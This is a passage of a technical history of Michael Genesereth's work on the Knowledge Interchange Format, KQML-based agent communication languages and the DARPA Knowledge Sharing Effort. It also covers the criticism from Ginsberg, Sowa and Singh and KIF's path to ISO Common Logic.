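# Michael Genesereth on software agents, the Knowledge Interchange Format and agent communication languages

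## The problem of making programs work together, and the DARPA Knowledge Sharing Effort

Michael Genesereth is a computer scientist at Stanford University, where he directs the Logic Group. He is best known for his work in computational logic, according to Stanford's profile *Michael Genesereth*. In this branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program holds its knowledge as logical sentences and reasons from them. In the early 1990s, he and his Stanford colleague Richard Fikes chaired the Interlingua group of the Knowledge Sharing Effort (KSE), a research consortium that received funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

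Much of his work in that decade concerned interoperation, in which programs exchange information and services to solve problems that none can solve alone. He wanted programs by different authors to interoperate without the authors first having to negotiate formats and protocols. His design has a logical language for the content of messages, the Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF), and another language for the messages that carry this content. System programs called facilitators use each program's description of itself to route and translate the messages.

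### Two programs and one chip

Different people write programs at different times and in different languages, so the programs' interfaces differ in the requests they accept and the form of their answers. Genesereth and Ketchpel (1994) add in *Software Agents* that the software keeps changing as programmers rewrite old programs, introduce new ones and withdraw others. Programmers will therefore have to rebuild any link made by hand between two programs. In *An Agent-Based Framework for Interoperability* (1997), Genesereth calls the resulting systems rigid, since developers often cannot change one component without further negotiation and programming.

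The software industry already had partial remedies. Mail programs from rival vendors could exchange messages because they all followed the SMTP standard, and graphics programs could exchange pictures in the GIF format. Directory services kept track of which program could handle which request. Brokers such as OLE and CORBA also forwarded the request and returned the answer. Genesereth found all of these lacking in expressiveness. Programmers can give one another definitions, assumptions and theorems about how a program behaves, but the existing standards could not carry them. The brokers also could not draw inferences from the descriptions they held, or detect when two programs used the same word for different things or different words for the same thing.

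His example involves two computer-aided design programs, one on a Macintosh and one on a Unix workstation, that have to exchange the positions of chips on a printed circuit board. The Unix program stores a position as two numbers, a row and a column. The Macintosh program stores it as a single number, 65,536 × column + row. A chip in row 10, column 16 is (10, 16) in the first program and 65,536 × 16 + 10 = 1,048,586 in the second. Both values can be recovered from the single number as long as row numbers start at zero and stay below 65,536. Dividing 1,048,586 by 65,536 gives the column, 16, and leaves the row, 10, as the remainder. But a program can't tell from the number alone that it should be decoded this way.

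Genesereth grants that this is a small job for two programmers, who can rewrite the programs to share a notation or write code to translate between them. He wanted to make that work unnecessary. The Macintosh program would issue an equation relating its own notation to rows and columns, then go on exporting positions as before, and system software would use the equation to translate. Programmers would need to document only their own program's notation. The Macintosh programmer, for example, would never need to learn how the Unix program works or what program will replace it next year.

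The example is easier than it might have been because the Macintosh program's equation mentions rows and columns, terms the Unix program happens to use too. If the Unix program had measured positions in millimetres from a corner of the board, somebody would also have had to supply the relation between millimetres and rows. Self-documentation works only if the documents together connect one program's terms with the other's, and they need a common language to do this. Supplying that language and the connections between terms was a large part of what the KSE set out to do.

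### The Knowledge Sharing Effort

The consortium, whose members built knowledge-based systems, had started from a different complaint. These programs reason from a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules about some subject. Neches, Fikes and colleagues (1991) observed in *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing* that builders created a new knowledge base from scratch for almost every system, even when several systems covered the same ground in medicine or electronics diagnosis. As a result, most systems stayed small or medium-sized. The paper proposed a library of reusable parts. A system builder would work more like a house builder than a sculptor, choosing components that ranged from bricks to prefabricated rooms and writing only what was new.

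Labrou and Finin's *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* dates the start of the effort to about 1990 and describes roughly five years of high activity, with dozens of researchers and rather modest government funding. The sponsors were DARPA, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the National Science Foundation and the Corporation for National Research Initiatives. AI was then in one of its funding "winters". *Ontologies, Semantic Web and Knowledge Sharing Technology*, a retrospective on the website of Tom Gruber, who helped lead the effort, says laboratories were producing impressive standalone demonstrations, each with its own private way of representing knowledge.

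*Management of Knowledge Representation Standards Activities*, Patil's final report to NASA on the years 1991 to 1993, describes a three-day workshop at which 40 AI scientists studied the difficulties of reuse. The organisers settled on four obstacles and set up a working group for each.

| Working group | Chairs | Obstacle | What the group was to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlingua | Richard Fikes and Michael Genesereth (Stanford) | Systems represent knowledge in different languages | A specification of KIF, and a collection of small worked translations into it |
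| Knowledge Representation System Specification | Bill Swartout (University of Southern California) and Peter Patel-Schneider (AT&T Bell Labs) | Languages of one family differ in arbitrary details | A common specification for one family of languages, and at least one implementation |
| External Interfaces | Tim Finin (Unisys) and Gio Wiederhold (Stanford) | Systems have no agreed way to query one another | The message protocol KQML, and a common interface to relational databases |
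| Shared, Reusable Knowledge Bases | Tom Gruber (Stanford) and Marty Tenenbaum (EITech) | Knowledge bases divide up the same subject differently | A survey of research, results from joint experiments, and a set of model ontologies |

An ontology here is a vocabulary for a subject area with formal definitions of its words. Neches and colleagues illustrate the need for one with two imaginary knowledge bases. The first divides objects into physical and abstract ones. The second divides them into decomposable objects, nondecomposable objects, conscious beings and non-conscious things. Even if both were written in the same language, a program could not combine them without information about how their categories relate. Other differences are only in naming. One system writes "Isa", another "AKO" and a third "Subsumes" for what their builders intend as the same relation.

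The groups progressed at different speeds. *The DARPA Knowledge Sharing Effort* (1992), by Patil, Fikes and colleagues, reported a reference manual for KIF and two testbeds that used KQML. The specification group had a second draft and had mostly debated which inferences every conforming system should have to make. It later finished its specification, for languages descended from a system called KL-One, according to the overview page *The Knowledge Sharing Effort*. The ontology group had the hardest time agreeing on its task. At a meeting in March 1991, some members doubted that the field was ready to standardise ontologies, and the group turned to small experiments in which two or more laboratories would try to share something specific. By the end of the NASA grant, Patil could report Ontolingua, a language for writing ontologies, and a public library of ontologies.

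Genesereth's aim overlapped with the consortium's but was not quite the same. Neches and colleagues expected people to take part in translating knowledge bases through KIF, aided by software, and much of what they describe happens while a builder is assembling a system. Genesereth wanted programs to translate while they were running, without human supervision, and he wanted this for ordinary software such as calendars and databases as well as for knowledge-based systems.

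### Ninety translators or twenty

Patil and colleagues did not expect everyone to adopt one language, although that would have been simpler. Builders choose specialised languages because these make their kind of reasoning efficient, and a standard language for all internal use would lose that efficiency. Since systems would keep using different languages internally, somebody had to write translators between them. The case for an interlingua, a common language that every system translates into and out of, rests largely on reducing the number of translators needed.

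Suppose there are N languages and every system must be able to send knowledge to every other. Translators run one way, so each language needs one into each of the other N − 1, or N(N − 1) in all. With an interlingua, each language needs only one translator into the interlingua and one out of it, or 2N in all. For ten languages, that is 90 translators against 20. (Van Baalen's *Translation Between Representation Languages* gives the pairwise figure as (N − 1)², which would be 81, but this is a slip.) With three languages, both schemes need six translators, and with fewer, the interlingua needs more. The interlingua helps most when a new language is added. An eleventh language requires 20 new translators under the pairwise scheme but only two with an interlingua, and someone who knows nothing about the ten existing languages can write those two.

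The count ignores differences in how difficult the translators are to write. Patil and colleagues found translation into an interlingua fairly unproblematic. Translation out of it is in general intractable, because a rich interlingua allows many equivalent ways of stating the same thing and a translator will recognise only some of them. Van Baalen's group translated a military planning knowledge base from a language called LOOM into KIF, and from there into a less expressive language, CLASSIC. The first runs carried over about half of it. Many of the failures came from mistakes in the step from LOOM to KIF, and after the group fixed these, about 20% still could not be translated. These remaining failures are weak evidence against interlinguas, because Van Baalen reports that CLASSIC could not express the sentences involved, so a direct translator from LOOM to CLASSIC would have failed on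 them too.

As the experiment illustrates, anything the interlingua cannot express is lost in translation, even if the sender and receiver could both express it. The Interlingua group therefore wanted a language at least as expressive as the ones it would connect. The group based KIF on first-order logic, which Van Baalen judged expressive enough for a broad range of those languages.

### What first-order logic provides

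First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements about objects and their relations. It has the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and two ways of generalising, "for all" and "for some". Take the objects under discussion to be the chips on one board, and consider the sentence "Every chip is soldered or sits in a socket." With *p* for "is soldered" and *q* for "sits in a socket", it becomes

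∀x (p(x) ∨ q(x))

where ∀x means "for every object x" and ∨ means "or". Now add a second sentence, ¬p(a), which states that the particular chip *a* is not soldered. From the two together it follows that q(a): chip *a* sits in a socket. Genesereth uses this same inference, with *p* and *q* left uninterpreted, to show one program answering another's question from facts it has received.

In logic, a conclusion follows from a set of sentences if it is true in every possible situation in which all of those sentences are true. Here, any choice of objects and of meanings for *p*, *q* and *a* that makes both premises true also makes q(a) true. If the second sentence had instead been p(a), meaning that chip *a* is soldered, it would not follow that *a* is not in a socket. The logical "or" allows both, so the premises are also true in a situation where *a* is soldered into its socket.

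This definition refers to sentences and situations, not to programs. Two programs given the same sentences may differ in how much they derive, but what follows from those sentences doesn't depend on how either program works. One of the Interlingua group's requirements had been that the language's meaning not depend on any particular interpreter. The logic doesn't specify that *p* stands for soldering. Someone has to settle that by agreement or by further definitions, which was the role of the ontologies.

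### Statements and scripts

Programs can also cooperate by sending each other instructions. Genesereth calls this the procedural approach, in contrast to the declarative approach, in which programs exchange statements of what is true. He names Tcl, AppleScript, Java and Telescript as procedural languages and acknowledges that they are simple and powerful. A sender can transmit whole programs as well as single commands, so it can give the recipient a task to carry out later or continually. The recipient can usually execute the instructions directly and efficiently.

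Genesereth objects to purely procedural communication. Writing a procedure may require facts about the recipient that the sender does not have. For instance, a script that moves a chip in the Unix program has to use that program's own commands. Procedures also work in only one direction. Code that computes 65,536 × column + row from a row and a column cannot recover the row and column from 1,048,586. A programmer has to write a second procedure for that, whereas the equation, read as a statement, can be used in both directions.

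He thinks the most serious objection to scripts is that they are hard to merge. This is a problem only when several agents send scripts to the same recipient, which must run them at the same time. For example, one script may be moving a chip while another is laying wires to the place where the chip used to be. Statements are easier to merge because two sets of sentences make a larger set, in whatever order they arrive. If the sentences contradict each other, a reasoning program can in principle derive the contradiction, but it still has to decide which sender to believe, and it can't do that by logic alone.

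Genesereth bases these arguments on the nature of the two kinds of language and reports no test comparing them. The point about direction is perhaps the least important, since a programmer can always write the second procedure. The point about merging depends on having many independent senders, but that is the setting he was designing for. Labrou and Finin later made a similar distinction: a message in an agent communication language describes a desired state, while a CORBA call invokes a procedure.

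Genesereth still required the declarative language to be able to express procedures, and he and Ketchpel count commands and scripts among the things agents send one another. He also required the language to be reasonably compact, so that a message would not be much longer than the same message in a specialised language.

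## How the Knowledge Interchange Format works, and the dispute over it

Genesereth and Fikes (1992), in *Knowledge Interchange Format Version 3.0 Reference Manual*, regard many of KIF's details as arbitrary and three of its features as essential. The first is that a reader can work out what an expression means without knowing how any program processes it. In their view, Prolog and Emycin lack this feature because they depend on specific interpreters. The second is that KIF can express every sentence of predicate calculus (first-order logic). Many relational databases hold only simple facts, such as "chip 1 is in row 10", and Prolog allows each if-then clause only one conclusion, so neither could express the sentence "Every chip is soldered or sits in a socket." The third is that KIF can describe ways of representing knowledge, so its users can introduce new constructs without changing the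 language.

Genesereth and Fikes compare KIF to PostScript, the language in which word processors describe pages to printers. A PostScript file is less efficient than a specialised format and harder to read than the page on the screen. But programmers can read it, so companies that make word processors and companies that make printers can work independently. KIF plays the same role between programs that hold knowledge. A program that receives KIF converts it into its own arrays and pointers, uses those for all its computing, and converts back to KIF only when it has something to send. Its users see tables, diagrams or English. People can read KIF and programs can reason in it directly, but Genesereth and Fikes did not design it for either purpose.

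### Words, terms and sentences

KIF grew out of a Lisp application and keeps Lisp's notation, in which parentheses enclose every compound expression and the operator comes first. A word that begins with `?` is a variable. The set of operators, such as `and` and `=>`, is fixed, and every other word is a constant. A constant may stand for an object, a function, a relation or a truth value, and its first use determines which, since its spelling does not show this.

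| Expression | Kind | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| `chip1` | Object constant | A particular chip |
| `(size chip1)` | Term | The size of that chip |
| `(listof chip1 chip2)` | Term | The list of those two chips |
| `(setofall ?x (above ?x chip1))` | Term | The set of everything above chip 1 |
| `(> (size chip1) (size chip2))` | Sentence | Chip 1 is larger than chip 2 |
| `(=> (apple ?x) (red ?x))` | Sentence | Every apple is red |

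Terms refer to objects, and sentences state facts about them. The last sentence in the table contains no "for all" because, in KIF, an assertion with a free variable applies to every object. The Macintosh program's equation for chip positions could take the form `(= (point ?c) (+ (* 65536 (column ?c)) (row ?c)))`, which covers every chip.

A second kind of variable begins with `@` and stands for any number of objects in a row. It is useful for words such as `+`, which can take varying numbers of arguments.

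### How a sentence gets its truth value

An interpretation connects the constants with some subject matter by assigning an object to each object constant, a function to each function constant and a relation to each relation constant. Suppose `chip1` stands for a memory chip with an area of 40 square millimetres, `chip2` for a clock chip with an area of 25 square millimetres, and `size` for the function that gives a chip's area in those units. Then `(size chip1)` denotes 40 and `(size chip2)` denotes 25. KIF treats a relation as a set of lists, and the relation `>` includes every pair of numbers in which the first is larger. Since ⟨40, 25⟩ is one of those pairs, `(> (size chip1) (size chip2))` is true.

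The truth of a longer sentence depends on its parts. A sentence with `and` is true if all its parts are true, and one with `or` is true if at least one part is. An implication is false only if everything before the conclusion is true and the conclusion is false, so "If it is an apple, it is red" is true of a pear of any colour. A `forall` sentence is true if the sentence inside it is true for every choice of objects for its variables, and an `exists` sentence is true if the sentence inside it is true for at least one choice.

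KIF fixes the meaning of numerals and of words such as `+`, but users choose what `chip1` and `size` mean. If the recipient takes `size` to mean the number of pins, the same sentence may be false under that interpretation. The manual's remedy is to send more sentences, each ruling out some interpretations, until only acceptable ones remain. Genesereth and Fikes concede that this is not always possible.

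### Quotation and definitions

A sentence does not name an object, so it can't normally be used as a term. Putting a quotation mark before it creates a term that names the sentence. In the manual's example, `(believes john '(material moon stilton))` means that John believes the moon is made of Stilton, without implying that it is. A variable can then range over beliefs, so `(=> (believes john ?p) (believes mary ?p))` means that Mary believes everything John believes.

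KIF treats the quoted sentence as a list of words, and so users can also describe its parts. Lisa, who is more sceptical than Mary, agrees with John only about what things are made of:

`(=> (believes john (listof 'material ?x ?y)) (believes lisa (listof 'material ?x ?y)))`

This is an example of the third essential feature, which can lead to contradiction. A language that can express claims about the truth of its own sentences can usually express "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Genesereth and Fikes avoid the contradiction by adjusting the meaning of KIF's word `true`, so that denying that a sentence is true means claiming that its negation is true.

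Definitions introduce new constants. A complete definition gives an exact equivalent, as in `(defrelation bachelor (?x) := (and (man ?x) (not (married ?x))))`. A partial definition only limits what the constant can mean. For instance, it may require that `above` hold only between objects that have a location, and that if one thing is above a second and the second is above a third, the first is above the third. Users could state all this in ordinary KIF sentences, but a definition marks it as true by definition rather than as a discovery about the world.

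The manual guarantees that a complete definition has no side effects, meaning that it never lets anyone derive a new sentence that lacks the defined word. One of the manual's definitions breaks this guarantee. It makes the first item of a list *l* equal to *x* if *l* begins with *x*, and otherwise equal to "bottom", an object meaning "no sensible value". But *x* is a free variable, so the definition applies to every *x*. If a list's only item is *a*, its first item equals *a* when *x* is *a*, but equals bottom when *x* is any other object. The first item therefore equals both, so *a* is bottom, and the same argument works for every other object.

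Richard Waldinger found an error of this kind with an automatic theorem prover, according to a message that Connolly (2001) quotes. The axiom for `first` implied that all elements are equal. The error is easy to fix, but a program that accepted the axioms and reasoned correctly could have proved anything, because any sentence follows from a contradiction.

### Rules and assumptions

An implication is a sentence, which is true or false. A rule, written with a doubled arrow (`=>>` or `<<=`), permits a program to add a conclusion once it has established the premises. Unlike a rule, an implication also works backwards, so if every apple is red and this fruit is not red, a program can conclude that it is not an apple.

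The difference matters in the manual's example about citizenship:

`(<<= (status-known ?x) (citizen ?x))`

`(<<= (status-known ?x) (not (citizen ?x)))`

With these rules, a program must derive either that Joe is a citizen or that he is not before it can conclude that his status is known. If the rules were implications, Joe's status would be known whether or not he was a citizen. The same would be true of everybody, including people about whom the database has no information.

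The operator `consis` lets a program assume something as long as nothing contradicts it. The rule `(<<= (flies ?x) (bird ?x) (consis (flies ?x)))` concludes that a bird flies if this is consistent with everything else in the database. Given only that Tweety is a bird, a program concludes that Tweety flies. If the fact that Tweety does not fly is later added, the program must withdraw that conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. In first-order logic, new sentences never cancel old conclusions. KIF has no built-in ranking for rules that conflict, so users must write the exceptions themselves, for instance by stating that a particular bird is abnormal.

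Genesereth gives an example closer to engineering, a rule that two things are not connected unless the database implies that they are. With this rule, the designer of a board with 100 terminals needs to list only the connected pairs, rather than state whether each of the 4,950 possible pairs is connected.

### The price of expressiveness

According to Genesereth, inference in core KIF (the language without rules and definitions) is semidecidable, as it is in first-order logic. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from what a program has received, but it may run forever if the conclusion doesn't follow. There is no general way to tell whether a search that is still running will succeed.

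Rules and definitions can remove even the guarantee for valid conclusions. With `consis`, for example, a program has to establish that "Tweety does not fly" does not follow from the database before it can apply the rule about birds. That search may never end, so the program may fail to reach a conclusion that the rule supports.

The guarantee for core KIF also depends on how one understands lists. The manual places all finite lists in every universe of discourse. In an exchange that Connolly (2001) took part in, Pat Hayes, a collaborator on the manual, stated that first-order logic cannot specify the set of finite lists. The reason is that any proof uses a finite number of premises. No finite list satisfies every sentence in the endless series "*l* has more than one item", "*l* has more than two items", and so on. But for any finite selection of these sentences, some finite list satisfies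 them all, so no proof can derive a contradiction from the series. Genesereth's guarantee therefore holds only if the axioms for lists also admit infinite ones.

A less expressive language would avoid some of these problems, but John Sowa, who developed a rival notation called conceptual graphs, thinks restricting the language is a mistake. In *Semantics for Interoperable Systems*, he summarises his argument that weakening a logic does not make any given problem faster to solve, and only makes some problems impossible to state. This is true of each problem individually, but a suitably restricted language can guarantee that a program will finish processing every message it accepts, which is impossible if the program accepts all of KIF.

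### Ginsberg and "the KIF of Death"

Matthew Ginsberg publicly attacked KIF before the Version 3.0 manual appeared. His article, *Knowledge Interchange Format: the KIF of Death* (1991), questioned whether a standard interlingua was practical and offered philosophical arguments against it. It appeared in the Fall 1991 issue of *AI Magazine* (Vol. 12 No. 3), which also contained the KSE's founding article.

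He doubted that one language could express every present and future scheme for representing knowledge. The designers of an interlingua can study only existing schemes, and researchers were still inventing new ones. KIF's development gives this argument some support, since in 1992 Patil and colleagues still listed uncertain knowledge and contexts among the extensions under consideration. A diagnostic system that rated a chip as 80% likely to be faulty would have had no ready-made way to express this in KIF.

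The other worry was that a standard might stifle research. A laboratory whose new scheme did not fit the standard would have a reason to change or abandon it, even if the scheme was better than what the standard allowed.

Ginsberg also sketched a "straw-man" KIF and suggested experiments to explore the issues. Sowa describes this alternative as based on first-order logic, with methods for extending the logic to represent other semantics. It is similar to Version 3.0, which has a first-order core and ways of describing new constructs. But Ginsberg was writing about an earlier version, so the similarity does not show that his criticism was mistaken at the time.

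KIF's defenders answered criticism of its expressive range by pointing to its third essential feature. Patil and colleagues cite Gruber, who had defined the vocabulary of frame languages in KIF. These languages describe things by classes and by "slots" with permitted values. With Gruber's definitions, a user could define a "guest meal" as a meal with at least one guest and only gourmet food, in much the same form as in a frame language. This approach works for schemes whose meaning can be stated in KIF's logic, but it helps less with schemes that use a different idea of what follows from what. Ginsberg's worry about future schemes applies most strongly to the latter.

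As for stifling research, a laboratory could still use any language internally and translate only what it wanted to share. Genesereth and Fikes also called their manual a "living document" and a work in progress. This reply is adequate for a laboratory working alone, but less so for one that wants to draw on a shared library, since it cannot share anything it cannot translate.

The call for experiments got the most direct response. Patil and colleagues acknowledged an "open debate" about whether anyone could specify a generally useful interlingua, and they presented KIF as a candidate for testing. Patil had built translators from CLASSIC and LOOM into an early version of KIF and tried them on simple knowledge bases. The trials exposed weaknesses in KIF, which the group then revised. Translating out of KIF was harder. Fikes and Van Baalen were building a tool that rewrote sentences into forms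 the target language could recognise and left the difficult ones to a person. Patil and colleagues conceded that the experiments had not yet placed severe demands on KIF. The experiments showed that KIF could express simple material, which Ginsberg does not deny in his argument about future schemes.

Sowa recalls that Ginsberg's criticisms annoyed many participants on the project's mailing lists, while others recognised the need for more expressive power. In *Informality in Knowledge Exchange*, Lethbridge and Skuce complained that the debate about exchange languages was mostly about syntax and formal semantics, and largely ignored knowledge that is only partly formal or that different systems interpret differently.

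### From draft standard to Common Logic

The next major version, NCITS's *Knowledge Interchange Format* (1998), was a draft proposed American National Standard. It keeps the three essential features but has only terms, sentences and definitions. It drops rules, and with them `consis`, as well as the chapter on sets. Ease of implementation replaced ease of translation, which had headed the 1992 manual's list of secondary aims.

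Some users wanted the features the committee had removed. *Interlingua*, an IBM presentation of a competing rule language, lists among KIF's major limitations that it is monotonic and cannot handle conflicts or set priorities. The presentation also reports that FIPA, an industry standards body for software agents, used this draft version of KIF to represent rules in its own draft standard.

Accounts differ on how KIF reached the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Sowa writes in his retrospective that the proposed standards for KIF and conceptual graphs merged in 2007. But Cover Pages (2002) reproduces part of a proposal, submitted to an ISO committee in October 2001, that already combined them as two equivalent notations in one standard. The proposal had separate parts for first-order logic, for an infinitary logic and for statements about first-order logic itself. It limited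 the standard to concepts that logicians and knowledge representation researchers universally accepted. This partly addressed Ginsberg's fear, since it excluded areas of continuing research.

The working group renamed the project Common Logic at a meeting Genesereth hosted at Stanford in March 2002. *ISO Common Logic Standard Proposed* (Sowa, 2002) explained that the group wanted to reduce any bias towards the two original notations. The standard would define abstract categories, such as "conjunction" and "quantifier", and state when sentences built from them are true. KIF would be one of several ways to write such sentences. "A cat is on a mat" is `(exists ((?x Cat) (?y Mat)) (On ?x ?y))` in KIF and `[Cat: *x] [Mat: *y] (On ?x ?y)` in conceptual graphs, and both would have the same truth conditions.

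ISO approved Common Logic in 2007 as ISO/IEC 24707. By then its designers had replaced an earlier semantics based on KIF, mainly for compatibility with LBase. LBase was a proposed common semantics for the languages of the Semantic Web, the project to publish machine-readable data online, but the web's standards body never made it a recommendation. Sowa attributes this to the designers of the ontology language OWL-DL, who wanted something less expressive.

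Another descendant, SUO-KIF, stayed closer to the original. *Standard Upper Ontology Knowledge Interchange Format* (Pease, 2004) describes this simplified version, which is used to write the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), a large general-purpose ontology. SUO-KIF was meant for people to write knowledge in directly, as well as for exchanging it. They can leave out the quotation mark when encoding "Mary believes that John likes Sue", and the reasoning software adds it if necessary.

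Pease also describes a workaround for variables that stand for any number of objects. Sigma, the software for working with SUMO, replaces each sentence containing such a variable with several ordinary sentences, for one object, two objects and so on up to a limit. If the limit is five, a relation with six arguments is not covered.

The latest applications of Common Logic on Sowa's list date from 2013, so the list doesn't show how widely people use Common Logic in 2026. These applications include a specification of part of UML (a diagram language for software design) and a set of tools that connects Common Logic to theorem provers.

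## The Agent Communication Language and the rules an agent must obey

A sentence in KIF is true or false no matter which program sends it or why. The sentence `(> (size chip1) (size chip2))` alone doesn't show whether the sender is reporting that chip 1 is larger than chip 2, asking whether it is, or sending a fact for the recipient to store. A program could add this context in KIF, with a longer sentence saying that at ten o'clock Joe asked Bill whether chip 1 is larger. Genesereth accepted that a whole communication system could work this way, but he thought it inefficient because every message would have to state its sender, receiver, time and history. He therefore placed KIF inside a second language, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), in which each message is one piece of a dialogue.

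Genesereth used the name Agent Communication Language (ACL) for the combination of KQML, KIF and a shared vocabulary. The KSE's External Interfaces group developed KQML, and Genesereth and nine others, including Finin and Weber, wrote the *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (1993). *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) wrongly credits KQML to Genesereth and Ketchpel. KQML has fields for naming the content language and the ontology, so its users can write the content in languages other than KIF, but Genesereth preferred the ACL combination.

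For the vocabulary, Genesereth proposed an open-ended dictionary of words for common application areas. Each word would have a description in English for people and annotations in KIF for facilitators. He wanted the dictionary to allow several ways of encoding a subject instead of setting one standard. It could define polar, rectangular and cylindrical coordinates, for instance, and each program would use whichever suited it. Facilitators would use the definitions to translate between programs.

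### Joe's question to Bill

Genesereth illustrates ACL with two agents named Joe and Bill. Joe begins by sending Bill this message:

`(request :sender joe :receiver bill :content (stash '(or (p ?x) (q ?x))))`

The word `request` is the performative, which identifies the kind of message. In the content, Joe asks Bill to store the quoted sentence, which means that every object has property *p* or *q*. Joe then asks Bill to store `(not (p a))`, which means that the object *a* does not have property *p*. The third message has the content `(ask-one '?x '(q ?x))`, which Joe uses to ask for one object that has property *q*. Joe labels this message `msg1` so that Joe can match the answer to the question.

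Bill infers that *a* has property *q*, in the same way that one infers that the chip must sit in a socket because it is not soldered. It then sends back `a` with the label `msg1`. Genesereth assumes here that Bill can draw such conclusions. If Bill could only look up stored facts, it would find no answer, even though it could read all three messages.

Genesereth also gives some shorter dialogues, in which the performative does more of the work:

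| Opening message | What the sender wants | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `(tell (> 3 2))` | To pass on a fact | None |
| `(perform (print "Hello!" t))` | To have the recipient print a greeting | `(reply done)` |
| `(ask-if (> (size chip1) (size chip2)))` | To learn whether chip 1 is larger | `(reply true)` |
| `(subscribe (position ?x ?r ?c))` | To hear about the position of any object | A `tell` message for each position |

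In the subscription, the recipient reports that chip 1 is at row 8, column 10. It later sends the positions of chips 2 and 3 as it receives them, without being asked again. It stops when the subscriber sends an `unsubscribe` message with the same pattern. According to Genesereth, KQML also supports delayed and conditional operations, requests for bids, offers and promises.

These shorter dialogues use slightly different language from the one between Joe and Bill. Joe sends a fact as a `request` to `stash` it, while the shorter dialogues use `tell`. Bill answers with `respond`, while the other agents use `reply`. A program written to handle only one form would fail on the other, though a human reader can ignore the difference. Differences in KQML were a serious problem in practice. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, observed in 1998 that KQML had split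 into many dialects and that agents from different research projects could not communicate.

### One meaning for every recipient

Programmers often compared agents with the "objects" of object-oriented programming, which also receive messages and hide their internal data and algorithms. In *Software Agents*, Genesereth and Ketchpel wrote that the main difference was the language of the messages. The meaning of a message can vary from one object to another. For example, `draw` might make one object display a picture and another deal a playing card, so a programmer has to know which kind of object will receive it. Genesereth and Ketchpel wanted agents to share a language in which a message means the same thing whichever agent receives it. They did not define agents by size, so an agent could be as simple as a subroutine, although most would be larger programs that keep running.

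A common meaning would let a facilitator replace one recipient with another without asking the sender to rewrite its message. KIF gives the logical words a common meaning, and the dictionary is meant to do the same for the rest. The meaning of the performatives is less certain, since Genesereth explains them through examples and informal descriptions. He notes that the sender of a `tell` message generally has no expectation about how the receiver will use the information. Two agents could therefore understand a `tell` message in the same way, but one could store the fact while the other discarded it.

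### What makes a program an agent

Genesereth counts a process as a software agent if and only if it behaves like one. When an agent starts, it must open an ACL connection to its local facilitator and describe its capabilities. From then on, it sends the facilitator requests when it cannot meet its own needs, and it does its best to satisfy the facilitator's requests. The implementation does not matter, so an old program qualifies if a programmer puts a translator between it and the facilitator. A person can also take part through a graphical interface that converts commands into ACL.

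Software agents, unlike agents in general, have a duty to satisfy requests. A general agent may accept another agent's request, decline it or negotiate for payment. A software agent gives up this freedom when it registers, and must then serve the facilitator whenever it can. In return, it receives the facilitator's services, and Genesereth considers this exchange worthwhile in many cases. In one of his examples, a scheduling program must arrange meetings on request but can rely on the facilitator to obtain the participants' calendars.

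Labrou and Finin remarked that Genesereth had gone as far as equating agency with the ability to exchange knowledge in an agent communication language. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, cite a more demanding definition, Michael Wooldridge's "weak" notion of agency, in which an agent is autonomous, perceives and acts on an environment, responds to it, takes the initiative in pursuing its objectives and communicates with other agents. Under Genesereth's definition, a currency converter that registered with a facilitator and answered its requests could count as an agent without having most of these properties, while a robot that explored a building on its own but reported in some other language would not count as one.

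The objection has some merit if the definition is supposed to capture what people generally mean by "agent". Genesereth needed it for the narrower purpose of specifying what a program must do to join the system, and a stricter definition would have excluded many of the calendars and databases he wanted to connect. His 1997 version requires an agent to register and provide services as well as speak ACL.

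In practice, an observer cannot always apply the test. An agent must serve requests when it can, but Genesereth also allows it to reply that it cannot answer, for example because the description of its abilities was too general. From outside, an agent that cannot answer may look the same as one that is refusing. Repeated failures might suggest refusal, but a facilitator would need a precise description of the agent's abilities to confirm it.

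### Meanings based on beliefs

Early accounts of KQML treated each agent as if it had a knowledge base, whether or not its program contained one. A `tell` message reported something in the sender's knowledge base, and a question requested something from the receiver's. Labrou and Finin later proposed a more formal semantics, which describes what the agents believe, know and want before and after a message. For agent A to tell agent B that X, A must believe X and know that B wants to know whether A believes it. Afterwards, B knows that A believes X, but B does not have to believe X.

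FIPA, the industry standards body that used KIF in one of its drafts, took a similar approach in its own language, FIPA ACL. It based this language on Arcol, which France Télécom had developed in the early 1990s. FIPA ACL's counterpart of `tell` is `inform`. When sender *i* informs receiver *j* that φ, the precondition is

B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ)

and the intended effect is B*ⱼ*φ. Here B*ᵢ*φ means that *i* believes φ. Bif*ⱼ*φ means that *j* believes either φ or its negation, and Uif*ⱼ*φ means that *j* is unsure but considers one of them more likely. The sender must therefore believe φ and must not think that the receiver already has an opinion about it. The sender's aim is for the receiver to believe φ too, although the message cannot guarantee this.

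Singh argued that such definitions make a standard impossible to enforce. Suppose an agent called Avi informs another, Bob, that it is raining. Avi has followed the standard only if it believes that it is raining, but this is hard to check. An inspector might look for the word "raining" in a part of Avi's memory labelled "beliefs", but most practical programs have no such part. Two programs with identical lists of beliefs could also behave so differently that it would be doubtful whether they believed the same things. Without a fixed criterion, Avi's designer can claim whatever is convenient, and compliance would depend on how the designer had documented the program. Singh thought this made the standard incoherent.

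He also thought the conditions ruled out ordinary conversations. At the end of a negotiation, Avi may want to say, "Okay, so the price is $5", to make the agreement formal. Avi already thinks Bob accepts this price, so the precondition for `inform` fails. FIPA had softened some of Arcol's conditions, but the formula above still rules out the message. The sincerity requirement also causes trouble in commerce, where one party cannot just assume that the other is telling the truth.

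### Public commitments and the right to refuse

Singh wanted the meaning of a message to depend on the public commitments it creates. He compared this to an auction at Sotheby's, where a bidder is liable for the price even without having intended to pay. In his scheme, agents join a "society" in roles that carry commitments. A seller might have to answer requests for prices, quote the same price to different buyers within a given period and honour a quotation if the buyer replies in time. Further rules limit when agents can cancel their commitments.

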